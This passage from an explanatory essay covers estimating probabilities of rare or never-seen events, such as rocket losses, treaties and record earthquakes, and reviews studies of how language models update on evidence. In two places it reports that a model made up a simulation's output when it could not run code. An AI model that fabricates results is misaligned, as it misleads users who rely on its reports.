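Rules of succession can also overestimate because, as Sevilla and Erdil point out, they all assume that the event will happen eventually, and sometimes the forecaster isn't sure that it can. Suppose chemists have tested a new fuel 40 times without an explosion. Before the tests, they thought it equally likely that the fuel could never explode under the test conditions and that it exploded at some unknown rate, with Laplace's prior over the rate. The 40 tests lower the probability that it can explode from 50% to 1/42. If it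 can, Laplace's rule gives a 1/42 chance of an explosion in the next test, so the overall chance is 1/42 × 1/42, or about 0.06%. Laplace's rule alone would have given 2.4%, about 40 times as much. Whether an event is possible can therefore matter more than the choice between Laplace and Jeffreys.

Laplace knew that the rule leaves out evidence. In his best-known example, he took recorded history to be about 5,000 years long and calculated odds of roughly 1.8 million to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow. He immediately added that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons. The rocket estimates leave out evidence too. If an engine failed on flight 38 but the rocket still reached orbit, an engineer would raise the estimated risk for flight 41, while every formula above would count flight 38 as safe.

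### Counting empty years

For events that can happen at any time, Sevilla and Erdil, who wrote their report for the research organisation Epoch, recommend a formula that needs no trials. If T years have passed without the event, the chance that the next t years also pass without it is

1 / (1 + t/T)

If events arrive at a constant but unknown average rate of λ per year, the chance of no events in t years is e^(−λt). The only prior over λ that stays the same when the unit changes from years to days has a density proportional to 1/λ. The total area under that curve is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution, but Bayes' theorem still works with it as long as the record contains an event. After S events in T years, the theorem gives a chance of (1 + t/T)^(−S) that the next t years will have none.

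With S = 0, this chance is exactly 1 for any t, which would mean the event could never happen. Sevilla and Erdil call that absurd and add one imaginary event, as Laplace did. The density of λ after T quiet years is then T × e^(−Tλ), and averaging e^(−λt) over it gives T/(T + t), the formula above. They get the same result by applying Laplace's rule to shorter and shorter trials. For the region that has had a quiet decade, the chance of a second quiet decade is 1/2, whatever unit of time the seismologists use.

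Their example is an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile. In mid-2022, about seven years had passed since the last one, and 7.5 years remained until 2030. If a forecaster knows only the date of the last earthquake, the chance of another before 2030 is 1 − 1/(1 + 7.5/7), or 52%. If the forecaster knows the dates of the last three, the estimate is 62%, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76% for the same three earthquakes. With 14 earthquakes going back to 1906, the two approaches nearly agree, at 56% and 60%. The choice of prior matters a lot when the record is short, and a record with no occurrences provides about as little information as a record of its length can.

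Like Laplace's rule, the formula also tends to overestimate, as Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge. After 76 years without nuclear war, it puts the chance of one in the next ten years at 12%, while Davidson's illustrative prior gives 7%. The formula is worst when the forecast covers a much longer period than the record. It would give a building that has stood for one year a 98% chance of collapsing within the next 50 years. Sevilla and Erdil present the formula as a quick substitute for Laplace's rule, and say that methods which use background information are better when there is any. A language model nearly always has some, so it has little reason to rely on either the formula or Laplace's rule alone.

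### Sequence models that learn to count

A model can learn Laplace's rule without being given the formula. In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) trained small models to predict the next symbol in strings of 0s and 1s. In each string, the probability of the next symbol depended on the symbol or symbols just before it. The researchers drew new probabilities at random for every string, so a model had to estimate them from the string itself. If all probabilities are equally likely at the start, Laplace's rule is the best possible method. For example, if the first five 0s in a string were each followed by another 0, the model should give a probability of 1/7 to a 1 after the sixth.

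Mamba is a type of model that reads a sequence while updating a memory of fixed size. A one-layer version matched the rule closely throughout a test string. A two-layer transformer (the design behind most large language models) also matched it, though less closely, and a one-layer transformer failed. Bondaschi and colleagues found that Mamba's memory stores how often each symbol has followed each other symbol, and that a number controlling forgetting stays close to 1, so old counts don't fade.

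Mamba was also trained on strings in which a special symbol marked the points where the probabilities changed, and it learned to set the forgetting number to 0 at the symbol and start counting again. This is the right way to handle trials that aren't exchangeable, but it's much easier with a marker, and the historical record has no markers where the causes of war change.

Whether a model learns to count depends on its training data. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on sequences of balls drawn from a fixed set of urns. A good strategy for predicting the next ball is to memorise the urns and work out which one the current sequence probably comes from. Another is to count the balls drawn so far and add one imaginary ball of each type, which is Laplace's rule for more than two outcomes. The transformers memorised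 when there were few urns and counted when there were many. For numbers in between, they often counted at first and switched to memorising after longer training.

The difference matters for unseen events. Suppose a type of ball is very rare in all the training urns but common in a new one. A model that counts will raise its estimate as those balls appear, while a model that has memorised the urns can never go above the ball's highest share in any of them. These results come from small transformers trained on a single narrow task, and a large language model is trained on far more varied data. But its knowledge of history may be closer to a limited set of memorised urns than to an unlimited supply of new ones.

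### Coin flips in ordinary language models

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested models with only ordinary training on text, most of them with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the token probabilities for "heads" and "tails" after prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Across 50 wordings, every model gave heads the higher probability. Stating in the prompt that the coin was biased had little effect unless the model had had instruction training. Models without it gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80% whatever the prompt stated.

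Example flips worked better than descriptions. As few as three brought the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, although even 100 did not make them match it. Larger models had no clear advantage. In the Pythia family, the 12-billion-parameter model generally did worse than the smaller ones.

To see how the models updated, Gupta and colleagues showed them 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 75% of the time in the first half and 25% in the second. They then fitted a version of Bayesian updating that multiplies the old counts of heads and tails by a number γ before adding each new flip, so older flips count for less unless γ is 1. The best-fitting γ ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-trained Gemma-2-2B to 0.91 for the instruction-trained Mistral-7B, and was 0.88 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. At 0.88, all the past flips together carry the weight of at most about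 eight flips, however long the record is.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' errors come mainly from bad priors and not from bad updating. That may be too generous. Some forgetting was appropriate in this test, since the coin really did change, but a γ of 0.31 discards most of the evidence after two flips. Forgetting would also be especially harmful for a record with no occurrences, because the imaginary loss fades along with everything else. If a forecaster started with Laplace's prior and used a γ of 0.88 on the rocket's 40 flights, the estimated chance of a loss would fall to about 0.07%, not 2.4%. (This is an extrapolation. The coins in the experiment landed both ways, and nobody checked whether the same γ fits a one-sided record.)

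*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found errors in the same direction with coins whose bias stayed fixed. It gave seven open models 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation, and after each flip compared the model's probability of heads with the one from Laplace's rule. The coins landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%. The larger ones, with up to 70 billion parameters, separated the three coins better but often overshot, giving probabilities near 0 or 1 when Laplace's rule gave one far from either. Overshooting is a serious problem with rare events, where the difference between 2% and 0.02% matters much more than the difference between 75% and 77%.

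### What changes when the model writes the counts down

A forecaster can make a correct estimate and still give it too much or too little weight when new evidence arrives. Under Laplace's rule, a loss on flight 41 would raise the rocket's estimated loss rate from 2.4% to 2/43, or 4.7%. A forecaster whose 2.4% estimate rested on evidence worth only ten flights should raise it to about 11%.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this hidden quantity, which they call the weight of a belief. They gave models the results of 64 coin flips, as a full list or as a summary of the counts, and then added 16 new flips to see how far the estimate moved. Since the list and the summary contain the same evidence, both should weigh as much as 64 new flips. Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the list weighed as much as 20 to 53 new flips, and the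 summary as much as 9 to 151. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. A model told "40 flights, no losses" may therefore change its estimate by a different amount after an accident than it would if given the full flight log.

Those models answered without any intermediate text. When Li and colleagues let three of them reason first, the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave 64 flips the weight of 58 to 67, whether the flips were presented as a list or a summary. A model that miscounted used the wrong total. Among the newest commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55 to 73% of the weight it gave the list.

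Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar benefit on harder problems. They invented protein classes and laboratory tests, gave the models a prior over the classes and the probability of each test result, and asked for updated probabilities as results came in. Without reasoning, all five open models they tested were far from the correct answer after only a few results. With reasoning, the three newer ones were almost exactly right on the simpler problems, and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that a harder version required simulation, but it made up the simulation's output when it had no way to run code. With Python, it wrote a working simulation and did as well as an ideal Bayesian.

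Filbry and colleagues also looked for incoherent probabilities in 30 sets of related forecasting questions. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, usually more than half of the sets were open to a Dutch book. When they asked all the questions in a set in one conversation, the number fell to 10% of sets for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set for Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters. A user who wants the chance of a loss on the next flight, the next ten and the next hundred should therefore ask for all three together. The user should also have the model write out the number of flights, its first-flight probability and the calculation.

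Current models do the calculation well. In the protein experiments, the researchers supplied the prior, but someone who asks about a rocket or a war usually supplies only the record, so the model has to find the first-trial probability itself.

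## Reserving probability for outcomes not on the list

A rocket flight either ends in a loss or doesn't, so a forecaster can name both outcomes in advance. Many other questions have outcomes missing from the forecaster's list. Robert Prevost, for example, was not on the Washington Post's list. Builders of early language models had a similar problem, because most of the word sequences a model could be given had never appeared in its training text.

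### Zeros in word counts

For much of the 1980s and 1990s, the standard language model was the *trigram model*, which predicts each word from the two before it. Training consists of counting how often each word follows each pair of words. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are 8 trillion possible three-word sequences, so nearly all the counts are zero. A model that uses raw frequencies gives every unseen sequence a probability of 0, which is called the *zero-frequency problem*. Because the model multiplies the probabilities of the words to get the probability of a sentence, a single unseen sequence gives even an ordinary sentence a probability of 0.

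*Add-one smoothing*, a remedy based on Laplace's formula, adds one imaginary occurrence of every word. This removes the zeros, but with a large vocabulary it gives unseen words far too much probability. Suppose the vocabulary has 20,000 words, and "out of" appears 1,000 times in the training text, followed by 200 different words. Add-one smoothing adds 20,000 imaginary occurrences to the 1,000 real ones. The 19,800 words that never followed "out of" then get 94% of the probability, and a word that followed it 100 times drops from 10% to about 0.5%.

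Smaller additions distort the estimates less. Adding 0.01 of an occurrence per word gives the unseen words 16.5% of the probability, and adding 0.001 gives them 1.9%. But the method gives no basis for choosing between these figures, and both rise if someone adds more rare words to the vocabulary. Forecasters who smooth this way over a list of possible events have the same problem, because they can raise the probability they assign to "something new" just by listing more things that have never happened.

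### Counting what has appeared once

*Good-Turing estimation* uses a sample to estimate its *missing mass*, the total probability of all outcomes that have not yet appeared in it. The estimate is the fraction of observations whose outcome appeared exactly once in the sample. Alan Turing had the idea during the Second World War, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a clerk has recorded the surnames of 10,000 visitors, and 1,500 of them have a surname that nobody else on the list has. The chance that the next visitor has a new surname is then about 1,500/10,000, or 15%. The reasoning takes four steps:

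1. Imagine that the next visitor has already arrived, so the list has 10,001 names.
2. If the visitors are exchangeable, any of the 10,001 could equally well have arrived last.
3. The last visitor's surname is new if none of the other 10,000 visitors has it, which means that it appears exactly once among the 10,001. The chance of a new surname is therefore the expected share of visitors whose surname appears once.
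4. The clerk has only 10,000 names, but the share among those will be almost the same.

The algebra is just as short. An item with probability p has a p × (1 − p)^n chance of missing the first n observations and then turning up in the next one. Its chance of appearing exactly once in n + 1 observations is n + 1 times as large, because the single appearance could come at any point. Adding up over all items gives an identity that *Forking* (2026) applies to the training text of language models:

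expected missing mass after n observations = expected number of items seen once in n + 1 observations / (n + 1)

Unlike add-one smoothing, Good-Turing gives unseen words a total probability that doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary. If 80 of the 200 words that followed "out of" did so only once, that probability is 80/1,000, or 8%, compared with 94% under add-one smoothing.

The estimate is also fairly precise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. With n = 10,000 visitors, the typical error is at most about 0.8 percentage points.

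The 15% has to come from the surnames already on the list, and the same argument shows how much to take from them. Suppose 600 surnames appear exactly twice, for a total of 1,200 visitors. If the clerk hides the surname of one visitor picked at random, there is a 12% chance that it appears exactly once among the rest. So the 1,500 surnames seen once should together get 12%, although they make up 15% of the list. The adjustment matters most for rare items. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), which traces an early form of the method to a 1943 study of Malayan butterflies, reports that in practice the method does much better than raw frequencies.

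But Good-Turing needs a long and varied record, so it can't replace the methods for records in which the event has never occurred. All of the rocket's 40 flights had the same outcome, so no outcome has appeared exactly once, and Good-Turing estimates the chance of something new at 0%. After a single flight, the estimate would have been 100%.

### A total, but no way to divide it

The 15% covers every surname that isn't on the clerk's list, and Good-Turing doesn't determine how to divide it among them. If there were 30,000 such surnames, all equally common, each would get 0.0005%. But the clerk doesn't know how many there are, and some will be much more common than others. To estimate the chance that the next visitor is called Prevost, the clerk would need outside evidence, such as a national register of names.

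People sometimes divide the remaining probability equally because they have no better method. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) does this, with a cap, when an interface reports only a model's 20 most likely tokens and some possible answers are missing. According to the paper, an equal share does not bound any one option's true probability.

Good-Turing can also be applied to a model's own answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) samples repeated answers to a prompt, groups them by meaning, and uses the groups with a single answer to estimate how much the sample has missed. If a user asks a model 20 times what could go wrong with a bridge, and three of the answers appear only once, there is roughly a 15% chance that the next answer will be new. This helps the user decide whether to keep asking, but it only estimates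 what the model would write, not what could happen to the bridge. If a model kept repeating one answer, as GPT-4o did when asked to vary its choice, the estimate would be 0% however many dangers the model had left out.

### Why a calibrated base model must make errors

A model can reserve the right total probability for unseen outcomes and still get nearly every particular one wrong. A theorem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes roughly this situation. The paper defines a hallucination as a plausible but false statement. The theorem concerns base models, which have had only the initial training on text, and facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

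In the setup, each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a set of possible answers and independently of every other question. Knowing one person's birthday therefore doesn't help predict anyone else's. Each of the N training examples pairs a question with either the correct answer or "I don't know", so the data contains no false statements. The *singleton rate* is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by N. Einstein's birthday appears many times, but other people's may appear only once, in an obituary.

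With a probability of at least 99%, any method of training then produces a model for which

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

W is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures miscalibration. Suppose the singleton rate is 20%, there are 100 million examples, and δ is 0. The two middle terms come to about 0.5% and 1.5%, so the model's error rate is at least 18%. (With only 10,000 examples, the term with N would be 90%, and the bound would be useless.)

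As in Good-Turing estimation, the singleton rate estimates how often a new text will answer a question that the training data never answered. If the question is a person's birthday, the writer of the text knows the date, but a model can learn only that such texts usually give one. If the model produces dates for unfamiliar people as often as real texts do, about 364 out of 365 of those dates will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate, so the bound could not be much higher.

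Calibration has a narrower meaning here than in forecasting. The answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/W make up some share of the text it generates and some share of real text, and δ is the difference between those shares. Even a model that has learned nothing and gives every response the same probability has a δ of 0. Training tends to keep δ small, because whenever the shares differ, scaling the probabilities of those answers up or down would improve the model's predictions of its training text. δ doesn't measure the accuracy of the probabilities a model writes out, so a base model could have a δ of 0 and still give terrible percentages when someone asks it about a war.

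*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports tests of how far this relationship holds. Miao and Kearns trained simple word-count models on 10,000 statements about films and varied the singleton rate, the share of facts that appeared only once. As it rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration rose as well, which is why errors could stay below the singleton rate. They also fine-tuned small transformers on invented biographies and again found fewer hallucinations when the singleton rate was lower. In one of these models, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training made calibration worse but cut hallucinations by about 40%. The timing mattered, since late repetition increased hallucinations in the two GPT-2 models they tried.

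### What abstaining changes

A model that recites the birthdays it has seen and answers "I don't know" to everything else makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because the model abstains far more often than real texts do, which makes its δ about as large as the singleton rate, and the two cancel. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and that later training could remove them if it rewarded abstention.

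Bad calibration alone doesn't prevent errors. A model that gives 1 January as every unfamiliar person's birthday is badly calibrated and still wrong almost every time. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, make this point more generally, using a related framework in which true statements are rare among all possible statements and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. In that framework, a model that makes statements from outside its training data will very probably make false ones, whether or not it is calibrated, and more data alone doesn't prevent this. Abstaining works because the model stops making statements about things it hasn't seen.

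But a forecaster can't use that solution, because every forecast about an unseen event goes beyond the data. A forecaster can state a probability instead. Kalai and colleagues give "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th" as an example of an unnatural thing for a chatbot to write, but it would be exactly the right forecast for someone who has no information about Kalai. The theorem also assumes that there is no pattern to learn, which is much truer of birthdays than of wars or elections. A model can often forecast wars and elections better than by splitting the probability equally.

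### When the next observation comes from somewhere else

Good-Turing assumes that the next observation comes from the same source as the sample. If the clerk moves to an office in another country, most of the surnames may be new, and the old list can't be used to predict this. With events, the source can change over time even if the observer stays in the same place. Someone who had recorded why travellers cancelled their flights between 2010 and 2019 might have found hardly any reason that appeared only once. The estimated probability of a new reason in 2020 would then have been close to zero, but a pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic that year.

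The observations also have to be independent, and texts about events are not. If fifty newspapers print the same agency report, a one-off event appears fifty times and no longer counts as something seen once. The estimate of the missing mass then falls, although nobody has learned anything more about the world. Even for ordinary text, a version of the estimate in *Forking* was too low when it predicted how often fresh text would continue a phrase in a way not seen in the training data. Its predictions did closely follow the difference between rare and common phrases.

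For events, the result also depends on how finely the forecaster describes them. If the categories are "war" and "no war", both have occurred many times, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next event is new is zero. If the forecaster records each war by its date, causes and generals, every war has appeared exactly once, and the estimate for the next war is 100%. Both figures follow from their categories, but only some categories are useful. An insurer estimating the chance that next year's claims will include a type the policy doesn't mention should use the policy's categories.

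### The fifth option

For most forecasting questions, nobody has 10,000 comparable observations. In practice, a forecaster can represent the missing mass with an explicit "something else" option, and can often estimate its probability from how often similar lists omitted the actual outcome.

Suppose a company is about to replace its chief executive, and the press has named four candidates. A model that considers only those four might give them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Now suppose that in 20 earlier successions with a published shortlist, someone from outside the list got the job three times. "The list missed the winner" is then an ordinary event with a record, and Laplace's rule gives it (3 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 18%. The four candidates share the other 82% in their old proportions:

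| Outcome | Four options | Five options |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 40% | 33% |
| Candidate B | 30% | 25% |
| Candidate C | 20% | 16% |
| Candidate D | 10% | 8% |
| Someone else | 0% | 18% |

Under the log score, adding the fifth option increases the forecaster's loss by 0.29 bits if one of the four gets the job. If an outsider gets it, the forecaster loses about 2.5 bits, while someone with only four options has an infinite loss. The 18% should be higher if, for example, the decision is a year away, and lower if the board has announced that it will choose from the shortlist.

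If a newspaper then names a fifth candidate, that person's probability should come mostly out of "someone else". People tend to mistakenly give an event more total probability once someone has spelled out its parts. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) recounts an explanation by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, who thought that spelling out the parts draws attention to them.

The opposite mistake is to ignore whatever is missing from the list. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment on why cars fail to start. One group of students saw six kinds of cause, such as battery and ignition problems, plus "all other problems", to which they gave 7.8% of failures. Another group saw the list with three of the six removed. To be consistent with the first group, they should have given "all other problems" 46.8%, but they gave it only about twice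 the original 7.8%. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the missing causes. A later experiment, reported in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject made a smaller error but still adjusted too little.

### Do language models leave enough?

No one seems to have directly tested whether language models give too little probability to "something else" in forecasts. The nearest evidence comes from multiple-choice questions where "none of the above" is the correct answer, which older models handled badly. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that even a 52-billion-parameter model chose the option too rarely, and that including the option made calibration worse. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ever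 chose it more than 48.5% of the time when it was correct.

The results from 2026 are mixed. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested models that answer questions about videos. The models usually gave "none of the above" a probability close to zero, even when no other answer was correct, and moving the option to a different place in the list didn't solve the problem. But the models in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) chose "none of the above" in 93% to 100% of cases when the other choices were random. When the other choices were the question's original wrong answers, the models chose it in 79% to 88% of cases on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, but in only 7% to 37% on lists from cases at the European Court of Human Rights.

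The models may have had more trouble with the court cases because all the choices look plausible. If so, they could have similar trouble with forecasting, where a list usually consists of the most plausible candidates anyone could think of. But forecasting may be quite a different task, because a model could recognise that a quiz answer is missing, while a forecaster has to leave room for other outcomes without knowing whether the list is incomplete.

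Sometimes a question limits the answer to a list that omits the actual outcome. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to give a probability for every listed outcome and not to add others. The probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, so the model could leave some probability for unlisted outcomes, but it isn't told to. The forecasting system in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) ensures that the probabilities of rival outcomes total no more than 100%. This check is sensible for a list that may be incomplete because it allows a total below 100%.

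Some questions avoid the problem because their answer options cover every outcome. The forecasting platform Metaculus asked where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record, and *FutureEval Spring Results* lists the options as warmest, second or third, fourth to tenth, and "Outside top 10". For a list of names, the user has to add "someone else". Before showing the model the candidates, it may also help to ask how often similar lists have missed the winner, so that it estimates the 18% before it has four plausible names to divide 100% among.

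## Estimating when there is no record to count

Rocket flights, conclaves and changes of chief executive come in series, so a forecaster can count them. The United States and China have never signed a treaty to slow down AI, and it makes little sense to ask how many times they could have. For an event like this, a forecaster can still work through four steps:

1. Widen the reference class until it contains some occurrences, try several such classes, and weigh them.
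2. Break the event into stages and estimate the probability of each, given the stages before it.
3. Extrapolate from smaller events of the same kind, or from near misses.
4. Allow for the chance that the argument behind the estimate is wrong.

Which steps apply depends on the event. Seismologists can extrapolate from thousands of smaller earthquakes, but an AI treaty has hardly any smaller versions to extrapolate from. When two steps apply, they use partly different evidence, so a large difference between their estimates suggests that one estimate omits something.

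### Choosing the comparable cases

The narrowest reference class for the treaty, past agreements between these two countries to slow down AI, is empty. A forecaster can widen it in several directions. The counts in this table are invented:

| Reference class | Treaties within ten years | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that two rival powers both had | 6 of 30 | 20% |
| New technologies that alarmed governments | 2 of 50 | 4% |
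| American proposals to China on strategic technology | 1 of 20 | 5% |

With weights of 30%, 30% and 40%, the estimate is 9.2%. A class should get more weight the more cases it contains and the more closely it resembles the treaty in the factors that decide the outcome, such as how easily each side could detect cheating. One treaty in 20 proposals is weak evidence, since one more success would have doubled that rate.

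Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the *reference-class problem*. Doctors told Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, a figure that Höltgen presumes came from data on women with the same genetic mutation. The figure for all women would have been far lower, and there may have been too few women who shared her mutation, age, diet and medical history to estimate a risk from. Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the problem affect all the main interpretations of probability, including the one on which probabilities are degrees of belief. A language model therefore still faces the problem if it calls its 9.2% a belief, although people usually associate the problem with defining probability as a frequency.

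Forecasters can bias the estimate through their choice of class, picking the weapons to get a high probability for the treaty or the alarming technologies to get a low one. Fixing the classes and weights before doing the counts helps prevent this. The need to justify a class also limits the choice. None of the three classes gives 60%, so a forecaster who wanted that answer would have to find a class in which most attempts succeeded and explain why the treaty belongs in it.

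When there is plenty of data, statistics can help choose the reference class. A University of Kent blog post describes a 2009 proposal by the legal scholar Edward Cheng to choose between classes with Akaike's Information Criterion. Dividing past cases into finer classes always fits the data at least as well, but the criterion penalizes every added class, so a finer division is preferred only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that making predictions about many individuals at once also helps, although statistical tools alone cannot solve the problem for one individual. The treaty is a single case without a large data set, so the forecaster is left with estimates between 4% and 20% and should report that range along with the average.

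A language model can list a dozen candidate classes in seconds, which is an advantage over a person who settles on the first one that comes to mind. The user should ask for the classes and counts before the probability, and check the counts. A model that makes up the output of a simulation, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the protein experiments, could also make up a history of arms control.

### Breaking the event into stages

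To find the probability that a chain of stages all happen, one multiplies their conditional probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened. For the treaty, a forecaster might give serious talks within ten years a 30% chance. Given such talks, a treaty might have a 20% chance, and given a treaty, there might be a 30% chance that it relies on cryptographic checks of what data centers are doing:

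0.30 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 1.8%

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that two AI forecasting systems, FutureSearch and Preseen, put the probability of such a treaty at 1% and 2.2%. The stage probabilities above are invented, so the resemblance is a coincidence. The first two stages give a 6% probability of a treaty of any kind, reasonably close to the 9.2% from the reference classes.

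Each stage should be estimated assuming the earlier stages have happened, but it is easy to estimate each one on its own instead. The overall chance of a treaty is 6%, which already accounts for the chance that talks never start. A forecaster who multiplies that 6% by the 30% chance of talks counts the difficulty of starting talks twice, and gets 0.5% for the whole chain instead of 1.8%.

Treating stages as independent can also hide a shared cause. Suppose a power station has two backup pumps, and each fails one time in 100 when operators need it. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail one time in 10,000. But if flooding causes a fifth of each pump's failures and always disables both, they fail together about one time in 500, 20 times as often.

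Estimates that multiply the probabilities of many stages are especially suspect. Ten stages at 80% each give about 11%, and a forecaster can divide almost any event into ten stages. Some of those stages should have probabilities close to 100% once the earlier ones have happened, but a forecaster who is reluctant to write 98% will make the product too low without noticing.

A chain also covers only one route to the event. The two governments might instead sign a treaty within weeks of a frightening accident, without the long talks described in the first stage. If that route adds another 1%, the total rises from 1.8% to about 2.8%. Forecasters are likely to miss such routes, since even professional mechanics barely noticed when half the causes of car trouble were missing from a list. To look for missing routes, forecasters can imagine that the treaty exists and write several different histories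 of how it came about. Any history that doesn't fit the chain needs its own probability.

### An earthquake larger than any on record

The largest earthquake ever recorded, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5. Suppose someone asks a language model for the chance of a larger one somewhere in the world in the next ten years. Seismologists have found that earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each additional unit of magnitude, a pattern they call the Gutenberg–Richter law. This makes a first estimate possible:

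1. The US Geological Survey (USGS) lists five earthquakes of magnitude 9.0 or more since 1900, in Kamchatka, Chile, Alaska, Sumatra and Japan. Over the 126 years from 1900 to 2025, that is 5/126, or about 4% a year.
2. The list gives magnitudes to one decimal place, so the smallest record-breaking figure is 9.6. This is 0.6 units above 9.0, and the rate falls by a factor of 10^0.6, which is also about 4. The result is 1% a year.
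3. At that rate, the chance of at least one such earthquake in ten years is 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%.

The continuous-time rule gives about 7% for the same question, because 126 years have passed without an earthquake above 9.5. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule would also give 7% for an earthquake of magnitude 12, which hasn't happened either. Extrapolation takes size into account and gives about 0.04% for magnitude 12, though that is still far too high.

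The count of five matches USGS's *20 Largest Earthquakes in the World*, but it is so small that long-run averages from 1.6 to 11.7 per 126 years are reasonably consistent with it. That range alone puts the ten-year estimate anywhere between 3% and 21%. Measurement error adds a little more uncertainty. The Kamchatka earthquake of 1952 is listed at exactly 9.0, and if its true magnitude was 8.9, the count falls to four and the estimate to 7.7%.

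Estimating the rate from smaller, more frequent earthquakes reduces the effect of chance. Kagan and Jackson (2011), in *Tohoku earthquake*, started from about 77 earthquakes a year above a magnitude of about 5.7, with the rate falling slightly less than tenfold for each additional unit of magnitude. They calculated that 5.2 earthquakes per century should reach magnitude 9. Five had done so in the previous hundred years, though they call the nearly perfect match a coincidence. Extending the same trend to magnitude 9.6 gives a 13% chance of an earthquake at least that large in ten years, so the inputs support a figure of around 10% if the trend continues that far.

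### Where the straight line has to bend

The line can't stay straight forever. An earthquake one unit of magnitude larger has about 32 times the seismic moment, a measure of physical size, but is only ten times rarer. If the line stayed straight, each unit of magnitude would therefore contribute about three times as much total moment as the one before. Corral and Serra (2019) point out in *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution* that the average seismic moment would then be infinite.

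Seismologists often describe the bend by a *corner magnitude*. In one common version, the rate of earthquakes at or above the corner is 1/e, or 37%, of what the straight line predicts, and it falls off steeply beyond that. Applying this version to the five earthquakes since 1900 gives:

| Corner magnitude | Chance of 9.6 or more in ten years |
|---|---|
| No bend | 9.5% |
| 10.2 | 8.5% |
| 9.58 | 3.8% |
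| 9.0 | 0.01% |

Corral and Serra found that corners from 8.6 to 10.2 fit the data, which would put the answer almost anywhere between 0% and 8.5%. But their catalogue began in 1977 and so missed the Chilean earthquake of 1960. With a corner at 9.0, only about one in 320 earthquakes of magnitude 9 would reach 9.5, as that one did, and the chance of finding one among five would be about 1.5%. The low corners therefore look unlikely.

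The movement of the Earth's plates is evidence from outside the earthquake record. Geologists can measure how fast the plates move, and over the long run earthquakes have to account for much of that movement. If small and medium earthquakes can't account for enough of it, there must be large ones. Kagan and Jackson use a corner magnitude of 9.58 for zones where one plate slides under another, although they describe estimates from this method as "annoyingly imprecise".

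Earthquake magnitude may also have a hard upper limit. USGS's *Can megaquakes really happen* states that earthquakes of magnitude 10 or larger "cannot happen", because they would need a fault extending around most of the planet and no known fault is that long. USGS's *Earthquakes, megaquakes, and movies* calls them theoretically possible but highly unlikely. Kagan and Jackson estimate a much shorter length from the relation between magnitude and the size of past aftershock zones. By their estimate, a magnitude 10 earthquake would break about 2,100 km of fault, and the zone from Japan to Kamchatka is about 3,000 km long. They suggest that one might occur somewhere every 475 to 1,750 years.

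This dispute changes the answer to the original question only modestly. Cutting the straight line off at magnitude 10 lowers the ten-year estimate from 9.5% to 6.4%, because most earthquakes above magnitude 9.5 would be only slightly larger. Live Science's *How big is the largest possible earthquake?* reports that geoscientists think an earthquake larger than Chile's could happen, though in few places. A reasonable answer is between 4% and 9%, or about 6% if the user wants one number.

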